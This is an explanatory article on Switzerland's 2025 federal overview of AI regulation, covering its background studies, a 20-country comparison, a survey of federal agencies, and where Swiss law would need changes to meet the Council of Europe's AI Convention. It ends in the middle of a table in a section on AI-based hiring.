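# Switzerland's February 2025 overview of AI regulation: its analyses, options and conclusions

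## What is the overview, and how was it made?

The Federal Office of Communications' *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) is a 37-page report to the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member national government, on whether and how the country should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The office published it on 12 February 2025 with three background studies, two of them longer than the report. Officials compare several possible approaches in the report but do not recommend one. The Federal Council chose an approach the same day in a separate decision.

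The office is called OFCOM in English and BAKOM, short for Bundesamt für Kommunikation, in German. It is unrelated to Ofcom, the British media and telecoms regulator. The office's German edition of the report is titled *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025). An *Auslegeordnung* lays out everything relevant before anyone makes a decision, which describes the report better than "overview" does.

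Switzerland had no overarching AI law in February 2025, and according to OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a web page of 28 October 2026, it still has none. The Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) wrote the legal analysis for the overview, *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024). It starts from the point that existing law applies to AI in full, including the constitution, the data protection act and the ordinary rules on liability. The government wanted to know whether existing law is enough.

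### From the 2019 finding to the 2023 mandate

The government had asked this before, in autumn 2018, when the economics ministry, acting for the Federal Council, convened an interdepartmental working group on AI. The group's 2019 report is the Staatssekretariat für Bildung, Forschung und Innovation's *Herausforderungen der künstlichen Intelligenz* ("Challenges of artificial intelligence"). The group examined 17 subject areas, from agriculture to the courts, and concluded that the general legal framework was suitable in principle. Swiss legal principles are mostly technology-neutral, meaning their wording is not tied to any one technique, so they also apply to AI. The group saw no need for fundamental changes, but found much to clarify in particular fields and warned that its assessment could change quickly.

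In 2019 the group could still describe each AI system as a tool for use in one specific context. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT have since made that description obsolete.

The group also asked for strategic guidelines, and the Federal Council adopted seven of them in 2020. They give federal agencies, and bodies that carry out federal tasks, a general frame of reference for dealing with AI, but place no duties on private companies. In 2022 the Federal Council added a competence network, the CNAI, to connect people working on AI projects inside the administration. As of 2023, the office responsible for each sector still dealt with any changes to the law in that sector.

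Pressure for a more deliberate approach came from both parliament and abroad. In parliament, Marcel Dobler filed a postulate (a request that the government examine a matter) calling for the legal position of AI to be clarified. Abroad, the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI, and the EU was finishing its AI Act.

On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council (2023) ordered OFCOM's parent ministry and the foreign ministry to produce an overview of possible approaches to regulating AI by the end of 2024. The order set no outcome in advance, but it required the ministries to build on existing Swiss law and find approaches compatible with both the AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty. They were also to look at activity in each sector and at technical standards, pay particular attention to fundamental rights, and assess what each approach would mean for budgets and institutions.

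Neither of the two foreign texts was final at that point. Negotiators finished the treaty in March 2024, and the AI Act is dated 13 June 2024. So for roughly the first half of the work, the officials had to aim for compatibility with documents that could still change.

The language versions differ slightly on what was supposed to happen next. According to the English text, the overview was made so that the Federal Council "can issue a concrete mandate for a regulatory proposal" from 2025. The German text adds *gegebenenfalls* ("if appropriate"), and the Federal Office of Justice likewise writes of a possible bill. The German is probably the better guide, since it fits the instruction to keep the outcome open, while the English could suggest that a bill was already planned.

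### Who wrote it, and who was heard

OFCOM and the Europe Division of the foreign ministry jointly led the work on the overview through the interdepartmental coordination group on EU digital policy, an existing body of about 25 federal agencies. The group normally monitors EU digital policy for the Federal Council and writes a detailed analysis every two years. The latest, the Interdepartementale Koordinationsgruppe EU-Digitalpolitik's *Die Schweiz und die Digitalpolitik der Europäischen Union* (2025), is dated one day after the overview. A core team within the group did most of the steering. It consisted of OFCOM, the Europe Division, the foreign ministry's Directorate of International Law and the Federal Office of Justice, and OFCOM also ran the secretariat.

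The Federal Office of Justice wrote the legal analysis with contributions from three other bodies. OFCOM described the AI Act, the Directorate of International Law wrote the chapter on international instruments, and the Federal Institute of Intellectual Property wrote the part on copyright and patents. OFCOM also produced the other two background studies, with the foreign ministry's support on the country comparison.

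Three of the four offices in the core team had helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's treaty, one of the two texts the team was assessing. Switzerland's delegation to the negotiating committee came from OFCOM, the Directorate of International Law and the Federal Office of Justice. In April 2022 the committee elected Thomas Schneider, a vice-director of OFCOM, as its chair, as the Federal Council (2022) reported. This experience gave the team expertise that the administration could hardly have found elsewhere. It is also a reason to read the case for ratification with a little care, because OFCOM counts consistency with Switzerland's own negotiating position among the arguments in favour.

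The main forum for exchange with people outside the administration was the Plateforme Tripartite, which OFCOM originally created to prepare for a UN summit on the information society and which is open to anyone interested. During 2024 OFCOM reported there on its progress, and participants from business, academia and civil society could present their positions. In May OFCOM and the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs raised the subject with the Economic Policy Commission, an advisory body outside parliament. In June AI regulation was a dominant topic at the Swiss Internet Governance Forum. On 11 September Albert Rösti, the member of the Federal Council responsible for OFCOM's ministry, invited experts from business, academia and civil society to discuss possible approaches.

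Federal officials met separately with representatives of the Conference of Cantonal Governments, which represents Switzerland's 26 member states, the cantons, on 26 September. The legal analysis had closed almost four weeks earlier. About ten cantons also take part in the Plateforme Tripartite.

In Switzerland, a consultation is the formal stage at which cantons, parties and interest groups comment on a draft law before it goes to parliament. The overview did not go through one because there was no draft law to comment on.

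### The documents and their dates

The country comparison is the Bundesamt für Kommunikation's *Analyse der Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz in verschiedenen Ländern und Weltregionen* (2024), which covers 20 countries. The survey of what Swiss federal agencies are regulating is BAKOM's *Überblick zu aktuellen sektoriellen Regulierungsaktivitäten im Zusammenhang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2024). Both come from OFCOM, in spite of the different names. With the legal analysis and the overview itself, the set looks like this:

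| Document | Length | Date on the cover | Covers developments up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 37 pages | 12 February 2025 | autumn 2024 |
| Legal analysis | 184 pages | 31 August 2024 | 31 August 2024 |
| Country comparison | 34 pages | 16 December 2024 | November 2024 |
| Survey of federal agencies | 54 pages | 16 December 2024 | summer 2024 |

The dates matter because the law was changing while the officials wrote. The Council of Europe's treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, five days after the legal analysis closed. The overview appeared in February 2025 but describes the situation in autumn 2024.

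The overview's executive summary lists four baseline analyses, but OFCOM published only three as separate documents. The fourth, an assessment of economic and European policy, appears only as a chapter of under three pages in the overview itself. It covers the AI Act's effect on Swiss firms, innovation funding, and the Swiss-EU agreement under which each side accepts the other's product conformity assessments (the MRA).

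This part also has the least data behind it. The Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) reports that it had no reliable figures on the size of the Swiss AI market and could not collect any within the limits of the project. It sent companies a questionnaire about the AI Act but got very few answers, which it thinks was probably because the Act was too new for anyone to have experience of it. The overview's account of what businesses want therefore comes largely from the meetings, where OFCOM found no uniform opinion.

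### What counts as an AI system

The 2019 working group listed typical features of AI, such as the ability to act largely autonomously, rather than defining it. For the overview, OFCOM used the definition in the Council of Europe's treaty, which is practically identical to the one the OECD adopted in November 2023. Under this definition, an AI system runs on a machine and "infers" from its input how to produce an output, which can be a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or content such as text. The output may affect the physical world or a virtual one. Its objectives can be explicit or implicit. Systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

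The key word in the definition is "infers", which separates AI from simpler software that only automates steps according to rules written entirely by people. The Bundesamt für Justiz explains the rest of the definition with examples. An image-recognition system takes in pixels and works out which object is in the picture. If a driving system predicts that the pixels from its camera show a pedestrian, it can recommend braking or decide to brake. Its programmers tell it to obey traffic law, and by doing so it also protects lives, which is an implicit objective because nobody wrote it in as a goal. Speech recognition adapts after deployment when it adjusts to one person's voice.

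Swiss law has no definition of AI. The Federal Office of Justice does not regard this as a gap for now, since technology-neutral laws cover AI without naming it. It would want a definition if Switzerland ratified the treaty, because some of the treaty's duties apply specifically to AI systems and it would have to be clear what counts as one.

OFCOM also distinguishes an AI system from an AI application, which it defines as the use of AI in a particular context. One application can contain several systems. The survey of federal agencies does not strictly follow either definition, because OFCOM let each agency decide what it understood by AI.

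### The AI Convention and the AI Act

The treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (AI Convention). It was drawn up at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and includes Switzerland. Fifty-seven countries took part in the negotiations, and the Council's Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024. It is the first binding intergovernmental agreement on AI. Its parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from design to decommissioning, but they have wide latitude in how they do it. The rules apply directly to public authorities. For private companies, each state must address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. The Convention does not list forbidden uses or create new fundamental rights. It does not cover national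 defence or most research and development, and states may choose whether to apply it to national security. It would bind Switzerland only after ratification.

The AI Act is an EU regulation and, for the most part, product safety law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and under the timetable that OFCOM had in front of it, most of the provisions were to apply from 2 August 2026. The duties depend on the risk that a system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, and there are four levels:

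- Systems with minimal or no risk carry no obligations.
- Systems with limited risk must meet transparency requirements.
- High-risk systems must satisfy strict conditions before they go on the market, such as risk assessment, good data quality and detailed documentation.
- Systems with unacceptable risk are, with some exceptions, illegal. An example is social scoring, which means classifying people by their social behaviour.

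The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Switzerland is not in the EU and does not have to copy the Act. Swiss companies can still fall under it if they sell AI systems in the EU or if someone in the EU uses what their systems produce.

The two texts also bear on the choice between sectoral and cross-sector rules, which runs through all the documents. A sectoral rule applies to one field, such as cars or health care. A cross-sector rule, which Swiss officials call "horizontal", applies in the same way to several fields, although it may contain special provisions for some of them. The Bundesamt für Kommunikation concedes that the distinction is not always clear. Since the 2019 working group, Switzerland has left AI rules to the sectors, with each specialist office adjusting its own laws. Some cross-sector laws still apply to AI, most obviously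 the data protection act, which covers personal data whether or not AI is involved.

### What OFCOM left out

The overview covers only federal law. Leaving out cantonal and communal law is a large omission in Switzerland, because education is essentially a cantonal matter and cantonal law usually governs how cantonal and communal authorities process personal data. If Switzerland ratified the Convention, the cantons would have to implement it within their own powers, but none of the four documents includes an analysis of what that would require.

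OFCOM also left out education and training, infrastructure, security and sustainability, to concentrate on legal and regulatory questions. The overview describes existing support for innovation but leaves new funding instruments to a separate government report due by mid-2026.

The Federal Office of Justice acknowledges that its work has limits even within federal law. It had little time, so it kept to the main legal problems. It could not always establish clearly whether new legislation was necessary, and it expects many points to need a closer look.

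The regulatory approaches are rough sketches. OFCOM did not draft provisions, decide which authority would enforce them, or decide whether new duties would go into existing laws or a new one. The mandate included setting out the financial consequences of each approach, but OFCOM said the approaches were still too generic for a serious estimate.

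## What did the country comparison and the survey of federal agencies find?

OFCOM wrote two of the three background studies to review the current situation before the Federal Council chose an approach. In one, it compared AI rules in 20 countries to see what Switzerland could learn from them. In the other, it asked Swiss federal agencies what they were already regulating or planned to regulate.

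### How OFCOM compared the countries

The Bundesamt für Kommunikation picked countries on six continents:

- Africa: Nigeria and South Africa
- North and South America: Brazil, Canada and the United States
- Asia: China, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates
- Europe: Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom
- Oceania: Australia

OFCOM explains a few of its choices of country but gives no general rule for the selection. For example, it wanted to include several of Switzerland's neighbours, and it included many Asian countries because of their importance in AI.

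The officials worked from spring to autumn 2024, mostly with public information, and Swiss embassies in the countries then checked the results. They used five criteria:

- **Content:** what kind of instrument it is, whether it is binding, and whether it regulates access to the market or protects fundamental rights.
- **Reach:** whether it applies to public authorities, private companies or both.
- **Scope:** whether it is sectoral or cross-sector.
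- **Status:** how far it has got towards adoption or enforcement.
- **Governance:** which authority enforces it, and with what penalties.

OFCOM applied the criteria only to countries where it found an AI-specific instrument, including bills and non-binding papers. Even so, only seven countries qualified: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other 13 entries are short descriptions, mostly of national strategies. Six of those 13 countries are EU members, whose main AI law is the AI Act, which OFCOM covered in the legal analysis instead.

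The research is also older than the December 2024 date on the cover. According to most of the footnotes, officials consulted the cited web pages on 10 June 2024, although they updated several entries in December.

### Canada, the United States, China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

Canada came closest to the EU's approach. In 2022 its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as one of three parts of Bill C-27, and tried to make it compatible with the EU's AI Act. The Canadian act would have set stricter duties for "high-impact systems", mainly to limit harm and ensure transparency. Companies that broke the rules would have risked fines of 10 to 25 million Canadian dollars, and individuals up to five years less a day in prison. The act would have covered only private companies in international and interprovincial trade. Canada already had a binding directive on automated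 decision-making in its own administration.

The United States, by contrast, bound only the government. Congress had not acted, so President Biden issued an executive order in October 2023 that told federal agencies how to handle AI across all fields. The order contained no penalties and put no direct duties on companies. OFCOM still expected it to affect some companies, because agencies had to apply set criteria when they bought AI systems. OFCOM also noted that the order might not last, because a president can revoke a predecessor's orders and the Republican platform had promised to revoke this one.

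China had three binding regulations in force, each for one kind of technology. The first, from March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms. Providers must protect minors and let users choose or delete the tags that describe them, and breaches can cost 10,000 to 100,000 renminbi. The second, from January 2023, requires labels on synthetic content such as deepfakes. The third, from August 2023, covers generative AI services. It requires providers to uphold socialist values, avoid discrimination and respect intellectual property, but exempts research and development.

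OFCOM classed the Chinese rules as sectoral, with some hesitation. A rule on recommendation algorithms covers a single technology but applies to both shops and news sites, so it isn't clearly sectoral or cross-sector. This probably explains why OFCOM describes the Chinese rules as cross-sector in one sentence of its conclusion and sectoral in the next.

The South Korean bill that OFCOM examined dated from February 2023. It followed the principle "permit first, regulate later" and was meant to cover AI comprehensively, in both the public and the private sector. It had provisions on high-risk systems, but it did not require providers to deal with the risks and offered no help to people harmed by AI. Civil society groups strongly opposed it because they considered it too weak.

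The United Kingdom relied on existing regulators. Under a March 2023 white paper, bodies such as the data protection, financial and competition authorities were to apply common principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, within their existing powers. A new central unit in the science ministry would coordinate them. The white paper was not binding and set no penalties. Of the five countries' approaches, the UK's was the most similar to Switzerland's at the time, since Switzerland also left AI to existing law and specialist offices. The Labour government elected in 2024 had announced a bill, but Switzerland's OFCOM could not yet tell what it would contain.

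### How well the entries support the findings

OFCOM's main finding is that approaches differ widely and that none is clearly winning. The five countries above are enough to bear that out.

It also found very few binding AI instruments outside the EU. It concludes that only the United States and China had domestic ones in force, and OFCOM notes that the American one was not a law passed by Congress. The count is not quite consistent, because if an order that binds only federal agencies qualifies, Canada's directive for its administration should too. OFCOM also looked only at the federal level in the United States, and its American entry omits the cross-sector law on high-risk AI that Colorado passed in May 2024.

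The Bundesamt für Kommunikation contradicts itself on whether countries are moving towards sectoral or cross-sector rules, the choice that mattered most for Switzerland. It finds no clear international trend in the executive summary, but in the conclusion it finds a trend towards cross-sector rules, citing Canada, the United States, Brazil and South Korea. The summary is the safer reading, because three of those four examples were bills and the fourth was an executive order that the next president was expected to revoke.

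The country comparison also finds that other countries seem to be adopting the AI Act's risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the danger a system poses. In 2024 the evidence for this consisted of draft laws and stated intentions. The summary names Canada and Brazil as examples. Brazil's bill resembled the AI Act in that it would ban some systems as too dangerous and allow fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of turnover. The conclusion adds South Korea, although the bill described in the South Korean entry gave providers no duties that could grow with risk. Australia had announced a risk-based approach and Israel's AI policy recommended one, but neither country had turned it into binding law.

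The weakest finding is that all 20 countries recognise a need to act on AI regulation. The four sentences on Nigeria cover a planned strategy, money for education and start-ups, and a research centre, but not regulation. South Africa had neither a strategy nor an action plan, though its government had held a summit in April 2024 to start work on a policy and a regulatory framework. Israel had considered whether it needed a binding framework and decided that it did not. OFCOM can still include these countries because, in the conclusion, it counts regulation as necessary "regardless of its form". That includes voluntary guidelines, so the finding gives little support to a new Swiss law.

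Several governments had founded AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks. A network of these institutes met for the first time in November 2024, with experts from nine countries and the EU. Switzerland was not among the nine, although it had taken part in the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park that prompted governments to found these institutes.

### What became of the bills and the American order

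OFCOM's entries for three of the five countries described above were out of date within two months of the date on the cover, before the comparison was public.

| Country | What OFCOM described in 2024 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Bill before a parliamentary committee, expected to pass before October 2025 | The bill died when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025 |
| United States | Biden's executive order, in force | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
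| South Korea | Bill of February 2023, without duties or penalties | Parliament passed a different law on 26 December 2024, in force since 22 January 2026 |
| Brazil | Bill that the Senate had passed on 10 December 2024 | The lower house had still not passed it at the end of 2025 |

The South Korean entry was already out of date when OFCOM finished it. OFCOM mentions the new parliament but describes the previous parliament's bill as still under discussion. South Korean bills lapse when a parliament's term ends, so this one had lapsed in May 2024. The law that did pass is stricter than the bill. It puts duties on providers of "high-impact" AI, requires labels on AI-generated content and allows modest fines.

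Three days after revoking the order, Trump told US agencies to review what they had done under it and to undo anything that hindered American leadership in AI. In December 2025 he set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Other countries on the list have since legislated. Japan, which OFCOM had described as leaving companies to regulate themselves, passed an AI law in May 2025, though the law mainly promotes the technology and has no penalties. Taiwan turned its draft into a basic law in December 2025. Within the EU, Italy passed its own AI law in September 2025. On 11 June 2026, Germany's parliament adopted an act to implement the AI Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Parliament adopted Act for the implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026).

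The finding that no regulatory model dominates still holds in late 2026, and the gap between the US and the EU has widened. Binding AI laws outside the EU are less rare than OFCOM found, at least in East Asia. South Korea has enacted a version of the risk-based approach, but Canada, the example OFCOM used most, dropped its bill. The general agreement that AI needs regulation was weak in 2024, and it is harder to defend now that the US has changed course.

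### What OFCOM asked the federal agencies

Each specialist office was adapting its own laws, so nobody had a complete list of what the offices were doing. In spring 2024 OFCOM sent an online questionnaire to 66 federal bodies, and 41 replied. OFCOM then added its own research.

The study covers what agencies were doing, planning and thinking. It is not a legal audit of each sector, as OFCOM left close legal examination to the Federal Office of Justice. An agency that reported no plans may have had good laws, or it may not have looked at the question yet, and the survey cannot show which.

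The agencies shared many concerns, though the weight they gave each one depended on their field. They wanted people to be able to recognise when AI is in use and understand how it reaches a decision. They were also concerned about discrimination, about privacy when AI systems are trained and used, and about cybersecurity, which here includes resistance to errors as well as attacks.

BAKOM groups the current and planned legal changes into ten areas, including energy supply, transport infrastructure, financial markets, public security and border control, health, the media and official statistics. Many of these changes concern the state's own use of AI. Agencies were building or already running systems that check data, for example to prepare internal decisions, and systems that help manage infrastructure such as transport.

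Some of the changes followed from the revised Federal Act on Data Protection (FADP), which has applied since September 2023 and led agencies to revise the laws under which they process data. Some agencies also considered AI in these revisions, because it can carry out profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The revised laws are not specifically about AI, so a search for statutes with "artificial intelligence" in the title would miss them.

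In other sectors, the pressure came from abroad. Aviation depends on international standards, so the bodies responsible for it were watching how standard-setters dealt with AI. Industries covered by the MRA, the Swiss-EU agreement on product conformity assessments, had to take account of the AI Act's product rules, and BAKOM concluded that the effects of those rules needed examining.

An authority can act on AI without new legislation. In late 2023, for example, the financial market supervisor, FINMA, told banks and insurers that it expected clear responsibility for AI, reliable systems, explainable results and no unjustified unequal treatment. Road traffic, by contrast, got specific rules in an ordinance on automated driving that took effect in March 2025.

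BAKOM concludes overall that the sectors are well placed, because existing law is technology-neutral, and that they need to act on particular points (*punktuell* in the German). In the Italian summary, this becomes a "fundamental" need to act, which is nearly the opposite and looks like a translation error.

### The 80% who wanted more than sectoral rules

The survey's most striking result is that 80% of respondents thought a purely sectoral approach was not enough and that a cross-sector one made sense. These were the offices that ran the sectoral approach, so their doubts deserve attention. In the free-text answers they gave several reasons:

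- Sector-by-sector work could not guarantee suitable rules for every sector in good time.
- Uniform requirements would give more legal certainty and keep the sectors' rules from drifting apart.
- Swiss rules had to stay compatible with EU law.
- A common approach would make better use of limited staff and expertise.

If the percentage refers to the 41 bodies that replied, it represents about 33 of them, or half of the 66 that OFCOM contacted. The 25 that did not reply might have answered in the same way, but they might also have been the offices with the least interest in AI and the least wish for new rules. The result is solid evidence that many agencies saw limits to the sectoral approach, but it does not establish that four-fifths of the federal administration did.

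The wording also covers both weak and strong support. An official who merely found some common rules acceptable could agree, and so could one who wanted a Swiss version of the AI Act. BAKOM draws the moderate conclusion that common rules could address problems shared by all sectors, while questions specific to one sector should be left to that sector. Each agency also decided for itself what counted as AI, so they may have had different systems in mind.

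Two of the reasons, speed and staffing, concern the administration's own workload rather than a lack of legal protection for people. An office with few AI specialists has an interest in someone else writing the rules. Its argument could still be right, since a small office may well write poor rules or write them late.

In 2024, OFCOM also checked how the 2020 federal AI guidelines were working. Just over a third of respondents wanted changes to them. This is compatible with the 80% result, since an official could be content with the guidelines and still want common legal requirements for AI.

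### What has followed inside the administration

The 2024 study also looked at how to strengthen coordination between federal agencies, and the Federal Council has since acted on this. The Bundesrat's *Bund plant gezielte Massnahmen für den Einsatz von KI in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025), a press release of 12 December 2025, announced a plan for carrying out the Federal Council's strategy on AI in the administration and a concept for strengthening the competence network CNAI. The Federal Council also approved a change to the ordinance on digitalisation. In September 2026 the administration dropped two of its planned AI measures because it had only two million francs for the work, according to a summary alongside Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026). A few weeks later the Federal Council adopted guidelines for using AI to automate administrative processes,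 according to Inside IT's *Bund beschleunigt Verwaltungsprozesse mit KI* (2026).

On 28 October 2026, OFCOM published a successor to the 2024 survey, the *Report on sector-specific measures for the regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. OFCOM describes it as an overview of current and planned measures in sectors such as transport, energy, health and the media. It is also meant to show where authorities work with AI and where there are risks, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026).

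The two surveys have much in common but serve different purposes. In 2024 OFCOM was collecting information, including the agencies' views on sectoral and cross-sector rules, for a decision the Federal Council had yet to make. By 2026 the Federal Council had chosen its approach, and OFCOM presented the new report as part of the accompanying non-binding measures. The respondents also differ. OFCOM says the new report draws on a survey of all federal agencies, whereas the earlier one drew on 41 replies. A longer list of measures in 2026 would therefore not by itself show that the agencies had become more active.

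## What would Swiss law need in order to meet the AI Convention?

In its legal analysis, the Federal Office of Justice went through the AI Convention article by article, set out each duty and asked whether Swiss law already fulfilled it. The office concludes that existing law would cover part of the Convention. Switzerland would need new rules to make AI systems more transparent, to assess their effects on fundamental rights and to ensure that someone oversees them.

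Ratification would not fill these gaps by itself. The Convention is addressed to states, and most of its provisions are too general for a person to rely on in court. A judge who found that Switzerland had failed to implement a provision would probably just call on parliament to act. The constitution also requires important rules, including those on people's rights and duties, to be set in acts of parliament, so the Federal Council could not fill the gaps by ordinance alone.

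### Public authorities, companies and self-regulation

The Convention's rules for public authorities also apply directly to companies acting on their behalf. States have a looser duty regarding the rest of the private sector, which is a compromise because some states had wanted to leave that sector out. A state can meet this duty by applying the Convention's principles or by taking other measures. It declares its choice when it ratifies and can change it later.

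According to the Convention's explanatory report, the other measures can be administrative or even voluntary. The Bundesamt für Justiz doubts that either kind would be enough in Switzerland. An administrative circular cannot normally impose duties on companies, because these restrict economic freedom and so need a basis in statute. The office's case against voluntary measures is weaker. It doubts that industry could achieve the Convention's aims without state action, but accepts that the state could act by supporting self-regulation or making it compulsory. It sees no other suitable route, so it assumes that Switzerland would apply the Convention's principles to companies too.

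How far they would reach depends on what lawyers call horizontal effect. Fundamental rights in Switzerland mainly work vertically, which means that they protect people against the state. They have horizontal effect when they also reach into relations between private parties, and this can happen in two ways:

- **Direct effect:** a person can rely on the constitutional right itself against another private party. The constitution recognises only one such case, equal pay for women and men.
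- **Indirect effect:** parliament and the courts give the right force through ordinary law. Article 28 of the Civil Code, for example, protects a person's privacy and dignity against other private parties.

The office would apply the Convention between private parties only where Swiss law recognises one of these effects, now or in future. For example, if a robot mower cuts only half the lawn, the owner has a warranty claim, but the Convention would not apply because no fundamental right is at stake. Ratification would therefore not extend fundamental rights to private relations that they do not already reach.

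The Convention's exclusions for defence, national security and research also limit its reach. It leaves out defence because the Council of Europe has no powers in that field. The option to exclude national security mainly concerns the secret work of intelligence services, not ordinary policing. Switzerland argued in the negotiations for including all of national security, so the office assumes that the Convention would cover the Federal Intelligence Service. Research is exempt only until a system becomes available for use, and only if the tests are unlikely to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Swiss fundamental rights continue to apply in all three fields.

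### Where Swiss law is sufficient

Under Article 5, states must prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes, including the separation of powers and access to justice. They must also protect people's ability to form opinions freely. The office finds that Swiss law covers these duties with a wide range of rules and sees no need to change the law for now.

The Federal Supreme Court can annul a popular vote if the result does not reliably express the free will of the voters. It does so only in very serious cases, for instance when someone spreads plainly false claims so late that voters can no longer check them elsewhere. Nobody has to prove that the falsehood changed the result, as long as this appears possible. That could help with AI-generated disinformation, whose effect is hard to measure. The data protection act gives political opinions special protection, which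 restricts the profiling of voters. The European Court of Human Rights also set limits on surveillance in *Glukhin v. Russia* in 2023, ruling that Russia had violated a man's rights by using facial recognition to identify and find him after he had protested alone in the Moscow metro.

The office's verdict of "sufficient" is fairly generous. It concedes that the voting rules apply only after a violation and don't address how disinformation is produced and spread. The Swiss ban on political advertising covers radio and television but not social media. The office also relies partly on a planned law on large online platforms. In August 2024 there was only an order to draft that law, and the Federal Council opened the consultation on it in October 2025.

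Under Article 19, states should ensure that important questions about AI receive public discussion and consultation with the groups concerned. This is easier for Switzerland to meet, because it already has a consultation procedure for important bills and voters can challenge new laws in a referendum.

### Where it falls short

Article 8 covers transparency and oversight. People should be able to get suitable information about an AI system, such as its purpose, its known limits and how its developers trained it. As far as technically feasible, they should also be able to learn why it produced a particular result. States must provide for ways to monitor and evaluate systems and to identify AI-generated content.

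Swiss law already requires some transparency. The data protection act requires openness about the processing of personal data, and the freedom of information act gives the public access to federal documents. Another law requires the federal administration to publish the source code of its software, with exceptions, but the code of a machine-learning system does not usually reveal how it reaches its results. Swiss law has no general duty to label AI-generated content or to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The office concluded in 2024 that the law was insufficient "at least for the public sector", and left the position of companies more open.

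The Bundesamt für Justiz discussed these duties again in nine short papers for its workshop on 27 October 2025, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025). The papers describe the practical gaps especially clearly.

Under Article 13, on safe innovation, states should allow controlled environments for developing and testing AI under official supervision, where appropriate. Swiss law permits many pilot projects, which try out a technology for a limited time and depart from certain rules. For example, the roads office can approve tests of automated vehicles, and the energy ministry can approve trials of new technology in the electricity sector. Regulatory sandboxes in the strict sense are rarer. In these, a company tests a product on the market or in a simulation, and the authority corrects breaches of certain rules without punishing them. The office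 finds the concepts vague and the legal conditions unclear, which gives companies some freedom to experiment but leaves them unsure what is allowed.

Article 14 of the Convention requires states to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from the use of AI systems. States must ensure that relevant information about a system is documented and made available to the people affected, so that they can contest decisions based largely on the system's use. Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards where AI significantly affects human rights. Depending on the context, people must also be told that they are interacting with an AI system.

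People in Switzerland already have considerable protection against federal authorities. An authority must establish the facts itself, hear the person and give reasons for its decision, although there are exceptions. These duties are hard to apply to machine learning systems, which find correlations in large amounts of data, and an official may be unable to say which facts led to a system's recommendation. Private companies have no comparable general duty to hear people and give reasons. The data protection act gives people some rights against both authorities and companies, but only over fully automated decisions.

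### What is largely missing

The biggest gap concerns Article 16, which requires states to have a framework for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The framework must cover a system's whole life, with repeated assessments, because some risks appear only after wide use. The measures depend on how serious and how likely the harm is. They include documentation, attention to the views of those affected and, where appropriate, testing before first use.

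The nearest thing in Swiss law is the data protection impact assessment under Article 22 of the data protection act. An authority or company must carry one out if its processing of personal data is likely to create a high risk. The Bundesamt für Justiz explains why this would not satisfy the Convention:

- It applies only to personal data, though an AI system can cause harm without processing any.
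- It is aimed at privacy and closely related rights, so it does not directly cover others, such as protection from discrimination, especially in the private sector.
- Skipping a required assessment carries no immediate penalty. The federal data protection commissioner can order one and threaten a fine of up to 250,000 francs, but first has to learn of the case.
- A company whose processing remains high-risk does not have to consult the commissioner if it has consulted its own data protection adviser. Such consultations are therefore very rare in the private sector.

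The third point, enforcement, would remain a problem even if parliament extended the assessment to all AI systems and all fundamental rights.

Article 26 requires one or more bodies to oversee compliance with the Convention. They must be independent and impartial, and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. In Switzerland, the data protection commissioner supervises the use of personal data, FINMA supervises banks and insurers, and OFCOM is responsible for some aspects of telecoms and media. Cantonal authorities and the courts also do some of the oversight. None of them covers the whole Convention, and some do not meet its standard of independence. The office concludes that parliament would have to legislate, whether it created a new authority or extended the powers of existing ones.

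### Example: a company that uses AI to choose job applicants

When a Swiss company uses an AI system to score CVs, the applicants' protection depends first on what the company does with the scores.

Suppose the system automatically rejects everyone below a certain score. Article 21 of the data protection act (FADP) covers decisions that are based exclusively on automated processing and have legal consequences for a person or affect them considerably. If the rejection meets that test, the company must tell the applicant that the decision was automated. The applicant can then state their point of view, ask for a human to review the decision, and ask about the logic behind it. These duties do not apply if the applicant has expressly agreed to an automated decision.

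If the company uses the same system but a recruiter looks at the ranking and decides whom to invite, Article 21 no longer applies, however much the ranking influenced the choice. The company still has to tell applicants that it is collecting their data, make sure the data are accurate and, if the risk is high, carry out an impact assessment. But it does not have to tell them that software ranked them, and they have no right to a human review of the score. This case is probably more important, since the office notes that AI often only supports decisions.

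In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's highest court interpreted a similar rule more broadly, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The Bundesamt für Justiz wants to monitor the ruling's effects in Switzerland, but says the particular features of Swiss law will have to be considered.

The ranking may also be discriminatory. The office cites an Amazon recruitment tool, which Reuters reported on in 2018, that had learned from ten years of hiring patterns and marked down women's CVs. Removing the applicants' sex from the data did not help, because the tool could infer it from other details. A tool can infer age and origin in the same way. Thirty years of work experience imply an age of at least about 45, and a postcode can be a clue to income or origin.

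Swiss law does not generally prohibit discrimination between private parties. Parliament has dealt with it ground by ground, so the applicant's protection depends on why the system marked them down:

| Ground | Protection when a private company hires |
|---|---|
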